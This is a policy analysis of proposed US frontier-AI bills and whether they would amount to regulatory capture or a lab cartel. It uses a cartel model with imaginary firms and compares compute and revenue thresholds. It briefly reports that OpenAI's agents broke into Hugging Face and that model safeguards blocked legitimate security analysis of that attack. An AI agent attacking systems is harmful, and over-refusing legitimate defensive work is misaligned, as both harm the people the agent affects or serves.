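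Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how self-interested rules win public support. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers liked the ban because legal drink competed with their moonshine, and Baptists liked it because they thought Sunday drinking was evil (Lee, *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*). The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that enriched the bootleggers. Yandle wrote that industry wants "protection from competition, from technological change" and from losses, in a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025). According to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), he also argued in 1999 that lasting social regulation needs the support of both groups.

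In the AI version, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the labs are the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because the Sunday ban did not restrict the bootleggers' own sales, while the frontier bills would apply first to the labs accused of wanting them. The labs could gain only if the rules hurt their rivals more or let the labs stop doing something expensive.

### The four conditions of a cartel

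The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the labs lose money because each must spend heavily to keep up with the others. It says that if pacing slowed all the labs down, they could cut that spending without fear that a competitor would overtake them.

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, and Thorne, its closest rival, each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with each other. If they agreed to halve their spending, each would save $5 billion and neither would lose customers. But if Thorne cut its spending and Harrow secretly did not, Harrow would give up its $5 billion saving and take business from Thorne worth $8 billion in profit, leaving it $3 billion better off than if it had kept the agreement. Thorne knows this, so it will not trust the agreement unless something enforces it. And if both kept the agreement, a newcomer called Wick could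 go on training and win customers from both.

The critics' argument therefore needs four premises:

1. The rules would limit output. Pacing would do this by limiting how fast models improve.
2. The rules would expose cheating. Evaluators embedded in each lab could see whether Harrow was training faster than it had promised.
3. The rules would punish cheating. The penalty would have to cost Harrow more than the $3 billion it gained.
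4. The rules would keep newcomers out. A licence that Wick could not obtain or afford would do this.

If all four premises hold, the government would enforce a bargain that Harrow and Thorne could not enforce themselves. This could happen even if everyone involved sincerely wanted safety.

The American Conservative offers two historical parallels. American railways once lobbied for a rule that made them publish their freight rates, so that no member of their cartel could win customers with a secret discount. The magazine thinks embedded evaluators would serve the same purpose. During the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, the New Deal agency whose industry codes the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. Swope tried to limit the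 plan to firms with at least 50 employees, a cutoff the magazine likens to the frontier threshold.

The railway parallel is the weaker of the two. A competitor could see from a published freight rate exactly how low its own price had to go. Thorne would learn nothing about Harrow's speed from an evaluator's report on Harrow's biological testing. Evaluators would help a cartel only if they measured speed and someone acted on what they found.

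The claim that the labs need relief from losses also fits some labs better than others. Erickson says OpenAI is on course to lose about $14 billion this year, but Anthropic reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

### Which bills meet the conditions

Most of the bills do not meet the first condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, Harrow could double its training budget and still pass every audit, because auditors would check its safety framework, not its speed. Harrow would not be fined for moving fast, and even if it were, the usual maximum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, far less than its $3 billion gain.

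The Act's halt power is also a poor tool for a cartel. An order against Harrow would leave Thorne and Wick free to sell, so customers would move to them. An official who favoured Thorne could misuse the power, which is a serious danger, but that would be favouritism towards one company rather than a restraint on competition among all of them.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes much closer, because it combines limits on pace with government evaluators inside the labs and a power to block models. Its effect on newcomers would depend on how soon they had to meet the same standards. If CAISI set the pace on safety grounds, Harrow and Thorne might still save $5 billion each, but they could not adjust the limit to suit themselves. If CAISI approved whatever limits the labs proposed, the critics would have a much better case.

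The MONITOR Act would require a newcomer with an advanced model to get approval before release, so the bill could meet the fourth condition. But a lab that won prompt approval for each model could improve its models as fast as it liked. The Sanders-Casar bill would suspend advanced work and require authorisation to resume it. The labs would save money during the suspension, but they would permanently lose the right to build superintelligence, which several of them are racing to develop.

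Jayapal's charter would create the highest barrier to entry. Broadband Breakfast reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Wick would need permission before it sold anything, and again every ten years. But the plan would bar a chartered company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, or from operating in search or social media. Google and Meta would have to break up to comply, so they have little reason to want this barrier. Anthropic, which runs neither a search engine nor a social network, would have less to give up.

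| Proposal | Limit on output | Way to detect cheating | Way to punish it | Barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, limits on pace | Yes, government evaluators inside labs | Yes, blocked models and civil penalties | Possibly, federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Only a wait before each release | Weak, auditors test models and not pace | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, for advanced models |
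| FRONTIER Act | Only temporary halt orders | Weak, auditors check safety plans | Fines, but not for speed | Low, registration that officials cannot refuse on safety grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only after an incident | Weak, incident reports | Fines, but not for speed | Low |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, a suspension and a permanent ban | Depends on the new department | Yes, including prison | Yes, authorisation to develop |
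| National AI Charter Act framework | No general limit on pace | Weak, safety certificates and tests | Yes, approval needed to operate | Very high |
| AI LEAD Act | No | No | Damages for harm, not for speed | No permission needed |

A private regulator could meet the four conditions more easily than most of these bills. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one last summer, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA. If the leading labs controlled a similar body for AI, they could write the tests, inspect their competitors, fine them and decide who could join.

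Sacks objects instead that the "self" in self-regulation is a "total fig leaf" for a government agency that would test and approve models, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He calls the agency a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China would win while American models waited for approval. He also expects voluntary standards to become compulsory and to disadvantage open models, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026).

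A long queue would delay Harrow as well as Wick, so delay alone does not make a cartel. The delay could still help Harrow if Wick ran out of money first. The objection applies to a bill that requires approval before any model can go on sale. It is much weaker against the American AI Security Act, which lets a developer release its model if the NSA misses a deadline of at most 60 days.

The critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative says the evaluator METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine adds that Anthropic has hired another evaluator, Accenture, for $1 billion over five years.

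An evaluation firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has an obvious reason to be lenient with it. But if evaluators were lenient with every lab, nobody would catch Harrow cheating, and the cartel would collapse. To protect Anthropic from competition, evaluators would have to be stricter with its rivals. So far, the critics have evidence of close ties but not of unequal treatment.

### Small companies and the pace limit

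Amodei answered the charge in a post on X in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Some of the law's lighter duties, however, apply to any developer above its compute threshold. Amodei also favours stricter tests for frontier models than for others, and a pace limit that would bind only the best models and leave other companies free to catch up. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued similarly in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

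An exemption weakens the fourth premise, since Wick could start a business and grow without a licence. But as Swope's plan shows, the exemption does not refute the premise, because Wick would face the rules just as it became a real threat to Harrow.

The pace limit is harder to judge because its effect depends on which companies have to slow down. Erickson says Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders stopped improving their models, Meta would catch up in about four months. If the rule stopped everyone, Meta would stay about four months behind for as long as the rule lasted. A separate column at Townhall assumes the slowdown is "meant for everyone", but Amodei says he wants the opposite.

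Even Amodei's version would give the leading labs some protection. The limit would apply to Meta's models once they were among the best, so Meta could catch up with Anthropic but could not easily pass it. Anthropic would lose its lead, but it would no longer have to fear falling behind.

Anthropic's draft federal bill contains no pace limit, and Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it was still working out whether and how to write one. The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, but as it stands it would do little to support a cartel. Some safety advocates object that it is too weak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it is weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act and objects that each lab would choose its own evaluator. If he is right, the draft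 may serve Anthropic's interests by requiring too little of it, which is a form of capture but would not keep competitors out of the market.

### Costs and motives

The labs' defenders point out that the labs are asking for duties that would cost them money. Amodei has said that warning about AI's dangers "is not in our commercial interest", according to Angelo (2026). But the warnings have not obviously hurt sales. By August, Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reportedly grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025, to $65 billion. That growth doesn't show that the warnings helped, since strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools would explain much of it.

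A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a testing requirement costs one AI company, Harrow, $50 million a year and a competitor, Wick, $20 million. If Wick can't afford the tests and closes, Harrow might take over customers worth $300 million in profit. If the rule exempted Wick, Harrow would still pay $50 million but wouldn't gain those customers.

Suspicion about motives is reasonable, but it can't settle whether a rule is good. A claim should be tested even when the person making it stands to gain. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July, whatever Amodei hoped to gain from his essay. The critics have interests too. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and LeCun worked for a company that released open models, so if a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, their arguments would fail as well.

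Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim. Sacks concedes that he does not see what the labs see in their unreleased models. Congress can't see it either, so it has good reason to discount what the labs say about those models and to read closely any text they offer, including who would select the evaluators. Congress's lack of access is also a reason to let outside evaluators into the labs, provided the labs don't choose them.

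Many of the warnings come from people with no AI model to sell. AP reports that advocacy groups and technical experts have joined industry leaders in urging Congress to act. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade.

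Erickson does not accept that such people are independent. He says in his Townhall column that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belong to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. He adds that Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Yandle's theory would predict this kind of alliance. But the Baptists in his theory are sincere, and a grant from an Anthropic investor does not show that a campaigner is insincere or mistaken. Such grants also don't explain the states' lawsuit. These outside warnings make it less likely that the labs invented the danger, though they don't show whether a licence, an audit or a lawsuit is the right remedy.

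Kahn argues more broadly that regulated industries can stay competitive, citing San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules. He grants that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and frontier AI, with five leading firms, has less competition to lose.

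### What the critics would do instead

Sacks would rely on the companies' own judgment, the threat of lawsuits and the market. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI already face huge product liability if a model enables a damaging cyberattack. He also argues that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, and he expects the labs to give up some power for reliability because it is good business. The European Union is strengthening liability by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes, but it also regulates developers directly through its AI Act.

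Two short pauses are some evidence that labs will slow down without a law. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, but only after its agents had done the damage in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has said it delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

Other critics put more faith in competition. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz favour "permissionless innovation", in which a company may build and sell a product without first asking the government. They discussed the idea with Sacks in *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026). The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with GLM, an open model, because safeguards prevented it from using Anthropic's models. The magazine concludes that Anthropic wants others to disarm while it stays armed. Hugging Face's difficulty shows that strict safeguards can hinder legitimate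 security work, but exempting verified security teams might have solved the problem.

Some free-market writers would accept a light federal law. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he also calls the accord that six companies signed with Trump in September "in many ways a positive step". Yet the critics' theory gives reason to watch that accord closely, since its signatories include the firms with the most to gain from shaping the rules.

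Sacks's proposal has a similar difficulty. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". The two companies, which he describes as a duopoly, would be agreeing to limit what they make. That is the first condition of a cartel, whether or not antitrust law would allow the agreement. They would have no evaluators to detect cheating, no penalty for it and no way to bind a newcomer. The agreement would do little to keep rivals out, but it would probably not last, because each company would have the same reason to cheat as Harrow and Thorne.

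## The case for strict rules written without the labs

Sacks would let Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a slowdown between themselves. Anti-monopoly writers, progressive legislators and consumer groups distrust the labs as much as he does, but they want the government to regulate AI companies more strictly than the companies have asked for, and they don't want the companies to write the rules.

Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that the industry welcomes regulation only "as long as it's regulation it has designed". He cites an October interview in which Altman called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits. In The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump "a fool" for saying AI needs no regulation, but does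 not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. After six companies signed the voluntary accord with Trump, Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Alaska Native News' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*.

This group fears that captured rules would be too easy on the labs, whereas free-market critics mostly fear that they would be too hard on newcomers. Wei and colleagues found the same worry about leniency among the 17 AI policy experts they interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), who were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others.

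Those who want strict rules written without the labs object to texts like Anthropic's draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The labs might also pay the evaluators. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced by members of Congress, has almost the same threshold, so keeping the labs out of the drafting would not by itself produce a stricter law.

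### What the coalition asked the Senate for

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate, where negotiators were working on a federal bill. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several groups that campaign on catastrophic risk. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, they asked for three things:

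- mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, set by the government and not by AI companies
- compulsory independent audits, with models examined before a company uses them internally as well as before release
- a federal floor that leaves states free to add stricter rules

They called this the minimum they would accept. Under it, a developer that met the standards and passed its audits could release a model without first getting a licence.

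The July text of the FRONTIER Act only partly meets these requests, because developers would still choose their own risk thresholds and auditors, and the bill would displace some state laws. Trahan's November revision would mostly meet the request on state laws. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, which both signed the letter, had questioned the preemption clause in the June draft as soon as the draft appeared. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to meeting the requests on standards and testing, because government evaluators would test models against government standards.

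After the midterms, more than 50 groups told Democratic leaders what they wanted from the chairs of the committees that will write these laws. Chairs should support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from political action committees backed by the industry, according to Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because Congress decides an agency's powers and budget, and a committee captured by the industry can deny an independent regulator both. But the groups were also seeking influence for themselves, so Congress should read their drafts as closely as it reads Anthropic's.

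### How the National AI Charter would work

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed the most sweeping of these plans on 1 October. She had held a hearing in September with four witnesses: a former Meta employee, a mother whose son died after following ChatGPT's advice, a co-founder of an Amazon employees' climate group, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry (News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*). None of them represented a company that trains frontier models.

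Her National AI Charter Act is a framework for a bill, modelled on the charters that national banks must hold. To sell an AI model, Wick, the imaginary newcomer, here assumed to be worth $20 million, would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

Wick would have to reorganise itself to qualify. Its board would need a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and an independent chief safety officer would report to that board. Every quarter its executives would have to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was safe and complied with its charter. Wick would have to bargain with a union, and it could not train its model on copyrighted work without permission and payment.

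If the model counted as high-risk, Wick would have to show that it was safe in an isolated government testing facility and get federal approval to release it. This approval would license the model, in addition to the charter that licensed the company. Broadband Breakfast reports that officials and certified non-profits could keep testing the model after release, and that federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

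Wick would need approval again after ten years. If it was worth $1 billion or more by then, Congress would presumably make the decision. Wick could lose its charter sooner for the worst breaches. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens this to a corporate death penalty.

Dayen (2026), in *Organized Money*, a podcast from the left-leaning American Prospect, asks why the country needs new regulations if it doesn't enforce existing law. The Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) gives a partial answer. Breaking existing law would also breach a company's charter and trigger mandatory consequences, so the company could no longer treat fines as a cost of doing business. This would help if current penalties are too small, but less if officials are reluctant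 to act, because they would be even more reluctant to close a company than to fine it.

### What the framework leaves open

The framework does not define "AI company". Marlow, the imaginary retailer that uses Harrow's agent to compare delivery prices, might become one if it adapted the agent and offered it to its own customers. A chartered company could not own a retail business, so Marlow would have to give up either the agent or its shops. A narrow definition would avoid that result, but might let a large company put its AI work in a subsidiary that the definition did not cover. Jayapal has yet to explain how the ownership rules would apply to particular corporate structures.

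If approval by Congress means an act of Congress, a company that crossed the $1 billion line would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A minority of senators could therefore close a company by withholding their votes. If 200 companies crossed the line, Congress would have to vote on an average of 20 renewals a year.

American legislatures have granted charters one at a time before. In the early nineteenth century most companies needed a special act from a state legislature, and the resulting favouritism and bribery were among the reasons states adopted general laws under which any qualifying business could incorporate. In December 1833, when the Second Bank of the United States was fighting to renew a federal charter that would expire in 1836, Senator Daniel Webster, who defended the bank, wrote to remind its president that his retainer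 had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual". A company whose existence depended on a vote every ten years would have a strong reason to court the people casting it. This is a serious flaw in a plan meant to reduce the industry's political influence, and Jayapal could remove it by letting the authority decide every application under published criteria.

### Separating models from infrastructure

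Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares this with the law that separated commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, confirmed on 1 December that Amazon Web Services would have to keep either its computing rental business or its AI models business and sell the other.

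Suppose Thorne, Harrow's closest rival, owns data centres as well as models and makes $20 million a year by renting computing to Wick. Wick then releases a model that draws away customers who brought Thorne $50 million a year in profit. Thorne would profit by refusing to rent to Wick, because it would lose the $20 million but win back the $50 million. A company that owned only data centres would have no model to protect, so it would keep renting to Wick.

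This works against Wick only if it can't rent elsewhere at a similar price, so the case for separation is weaker while several cloud companies compete. Separate companies might also coordinate less well than Google, which designs chips, runs data centres and uses both to train models. The framework would also prohibit cross-equity stakes. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while supplying it with computing power. Those investments give them influence over a rival, but they also helped it grow. A ban would make a similar start-up more independent but harder to finance.

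### Safeguards against capture

Carpenter and Moss, who edited the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, a rule serves the industry so thoroughly that the public would be better off without it. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public still benefits. Evidence of influence is therefore not enough to justify scrapping a rule, since it may be better to protect the regulator from that influence. Wei and colleagues, like contributors to the book, suggest several ways to do that.

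One option is to pay someone to argue the public's side. An AI company can afford to send lawyers to every meeting about a draft rule, while a hospital that might one day suffer an attack has little reason to send anyone. Daniel Schwarcz's chapter on insurance describes programmes that support consumer representatives in dealings with regulators. The closest equivalent in the current plans is Jayapal's council of attorneys general, who have their own staff and legal powers. Her public-interest director would sit on the company's board, where the other directors could outvote them, and would not represent the public before the agency.

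Congress has made more progress on expertise. Nolan McCarty argues in the same book that the more complex an industry is, the more its regulator has to rely on the industry to explain it. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million now, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The extra $85 million could pay 170 people $500,000 each if CAISI spent none of it on computers. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year before CAISI could spend it.

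CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses, according to a separate summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Fees protect a regulator from budget cuts but can make it depend on a few companies. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, the savings bank that failed in 2008, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the income of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished. There are only about five frontier labs, so an AI regulator that relied on fees could be even more dependent. A levy set by statute would reduce the problem, because no company could escape it by changing regulators or threatening to leave.

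Limits on moving between agency and industry are harder to find in the current bills. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the staff of their proposed oversight body, but the FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts mainly concern private auditors. General ethics law stops senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave. Banking law goes further and bars senior examiners, in their first year after leaving, from working for a bank they supervised. Congress could apply that rule to the evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside labs. A much longer ban could backfire, because many of the people qualified to test frontier models work at the labs and might refuse a government job that kept them from going back.

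The current bills also give little attention to public records of lobbying contacts. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, generally requires anyone who privately lobbies its staff about a pending rule to file a public summary of the meeting. A similar requirement would be a small burden on an AI regulator. Outsiders could compare what a lab asked for with the final rule and use that evidence to argue about the lab's influence. The requirement would not cover meetings with members of Congress, where the present drafts began.

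### Whether strict rules would keep out newcomers

Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that admitting only companies that comply would break Big Tech's hold on AI and "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". Separating models from infrastructure could help Wick, but the charter itself would make it harder for Wick to compete. Wick would need three specified directors, a chief safety officer and a government decision before it earned anything. Its established competitors would have more money and staff to meet the same duties, though they would also have to sell businesses.

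As Wick grew, an investor might also hesitate to value it at $1.1 billion if Wick would then need Congress's permission to continue. Wick might therefore stay small or sell itself to a company that already held a charter.

Banking offers mixed evidence on whether charters keep out new firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, more than 100 new banks opened in a typical year in the United States, and afterwards almost none did. Many bankers blamed stricter regulation. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least 75 per cent of the fall even without any change in the rules. This suggests that a charter system need not close a market. But regulation may still have contributed to the fall, and the estimate does not measure the effect of requiring charters in an industry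 that never had them.

An exemption for companies below a set size would answer most of this objection. They could register and remain liable for harm, and would need a charter only for a high-risk model. But Jayapal's framework would apply to every AI company, and her press release describes the charter as "a mandatory price of entry into the AI industry". Although her plan is meant to weaken the largest companies, it would therefore regulate the smallest more heavily than most of the bills the labs support would.

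### Whether outsiders could write good rules

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, has said that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the AI companies to understand the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. He concludes that safeguards should be voluntary. That does not follow, because Congress can hire experts, but the gap in knowledge is real. A legislator worried about cyberattacks might require every model to refuse questions about hacking, which would hinder both criminals and the people repairing the damage. Anthropic's safeguards hindered Hugging Face in this way when it tried to investigate the July attack.

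A regulator can get information from the labs without letting them draft its rules. It could require the labs to hand over their test results and incident records. It could then publish a proposed rule and invite written comments from anyone, including the labs. Federal agencies already make many rules this way. A lab could argue that a rule meant to prevent hacking would also keep defenders from doing their work, but it would have to do so in public, and a security company could confirm or dispute the claim.

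Representative Khanna's planned bill would go further and place independent auditors in every frontier lab, required to report directly to a new federal agency. Auditors who work beside a lab's staff every day would learn things that written reports leave out. They might also adopt the lab's outlook, which conflict-of-interest rules don't prevent. Bank regulators try to limit this risk by rotating their lead examiners, and an AI agency could do the same if it had enough qualified people.

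Ramzanali and Lenhart want one new expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection together, because AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and personal data that Congress never properly regulated. Such an agency could notice when a safety rule would also strengthen a cloud company's hold on its customers, which an office responsible only for testing might miss. But companies would have only one regulator to win over. Jayapal's framework offers some protection against that, because state attorneys general could enforce the federal requirements if the agency did not.

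## Which companies the thresholds would cover

Unlike Jayapal's charter, most of the other bills set thresholds for computing, revenue or spending, which their sponsors say will spare start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that the bill would cover only a "handful of companies".

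He is right about the Act's heaviest duties, which would probably fall on about five companies. But its lightest duties, to report on new models and serious incidents, would apply to any company, whatever its revenue, that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Training a model that large costs very roughly $140 million in computing. The Act would therefore exempt nearly all start-ups, but it would cover one that tried to match the leading labs in scale.

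### The tests compared

Almost every threshold would cover the five leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), so the thresholds differ mainly in which smaller organisations they cover. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. In 2024, its founders planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, gives its models away. Its 2025 model OLMo 2 32B took about a ninetieth of 10^26 operations to train.

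The names in the table are inferences from public figures, because the leading labs rarely disclose how much computing they use.

| Proposal | Test | Probably inside | Probably outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, all frontier developers | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The five labs; Safe Superintelligence if it trains at that scale | Allen Institute |
| SB 53, large developers | Also more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | The five labs | Safe Superintelligence, Allen Institute |
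| Great American AI Act draft, all frontier developers | Trained a frontier model; more than $50 million revenue | The five labs | Safe Superintelligence, Allen Institute |
| Great American AI Act draft, large developers | Also more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | The five labs | Safe Superintelligence, Allen Institute |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The five labs; Safe Superintelligence if it trains at that scale | Allen Institute |
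| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | The five labs | Safe Superintelligence while it sells nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | The five labs | Almost any start-up |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, plus either more than $500 million a year from AI or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | The five labs | Allen Institute; Safe Superintelligence unless it spends $1 billion a year |
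| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of training compute, and at least $500 million earned from the system the year before | OpenAI, Anthropic, probably Google | Safe Superintelligence, Allen Institute; possibly Meta |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Probably the five labs | Depends on the definition of "advanced" |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier labs | Probably the five labs | Depends on the definition of "frontier" |

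The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act required $50 million in revenue even for its lowest tier, while the state laws set a revenue requirement, a higher one, only for their "large" tier. A lab like Safe Superintelligence, with billions of dollars and no sales, would have had no duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act closes most of that gap by dropping the revenue requirement from its lowest tier. But its "large" tier requires both revenue and spending, so a lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor.

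Anthropic's framework would cover that lab, because a company needs to meet only one of the framework's two financial tests, as Baker Botts explains. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters Anthropic's draft bill represents the framework's proposals, so the bill probably keeps the same thresholds.

The AI Kill Switch Act could take more than a year to cover a new model, because an operator must have earned $500 million from the system itself in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Harrow, the imaginary developer, released a model on 1 October 2027 and earned $100 million a month from it, the model would earn $300 million that year. If the bill means calendar years, the model would then be exempt throughout 2028. Harrow would not have to be able to shut it down until January 2029, fifteen months after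 release, and might already have replaced it by then. The Department of Homeland Security could avoid this delay by treating successive versions as one system.

The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a company's affiliates, so a rich company could not avoid the upper tiers by training models in a poor subsidiary. But the House text defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", while an Illinois bill covers control exercised "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the federal wording would leave out a parent that owned its AI lab directly. This could matter for xAI, which merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and might reach the top tier only if SpaceX's revenue is counted. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but Congress could settle the matter by adding the word "directly".

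The public descriptions of two of the most demanding bills give no numerical threshold. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as applying to advanced models, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says SAFE would impose duties on "frontier labs". A start-up could not tell from either phrase whether it would need to prepare. Senator Warner has a separate proposal also called the SAFE AI Act, according to Crowell & Moring.

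### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

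The formula counts only active parameters because many models use just part of their network for each token. Suppose Harrow's model has 500 billion active parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 per cent above the usual threshold.

That threshold was high when legislators first adopted it. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, less than half of the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 with 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Both were among the best downloadable models of their time.

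A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and cost $2 an hour to rent. The run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish it in 29 days.

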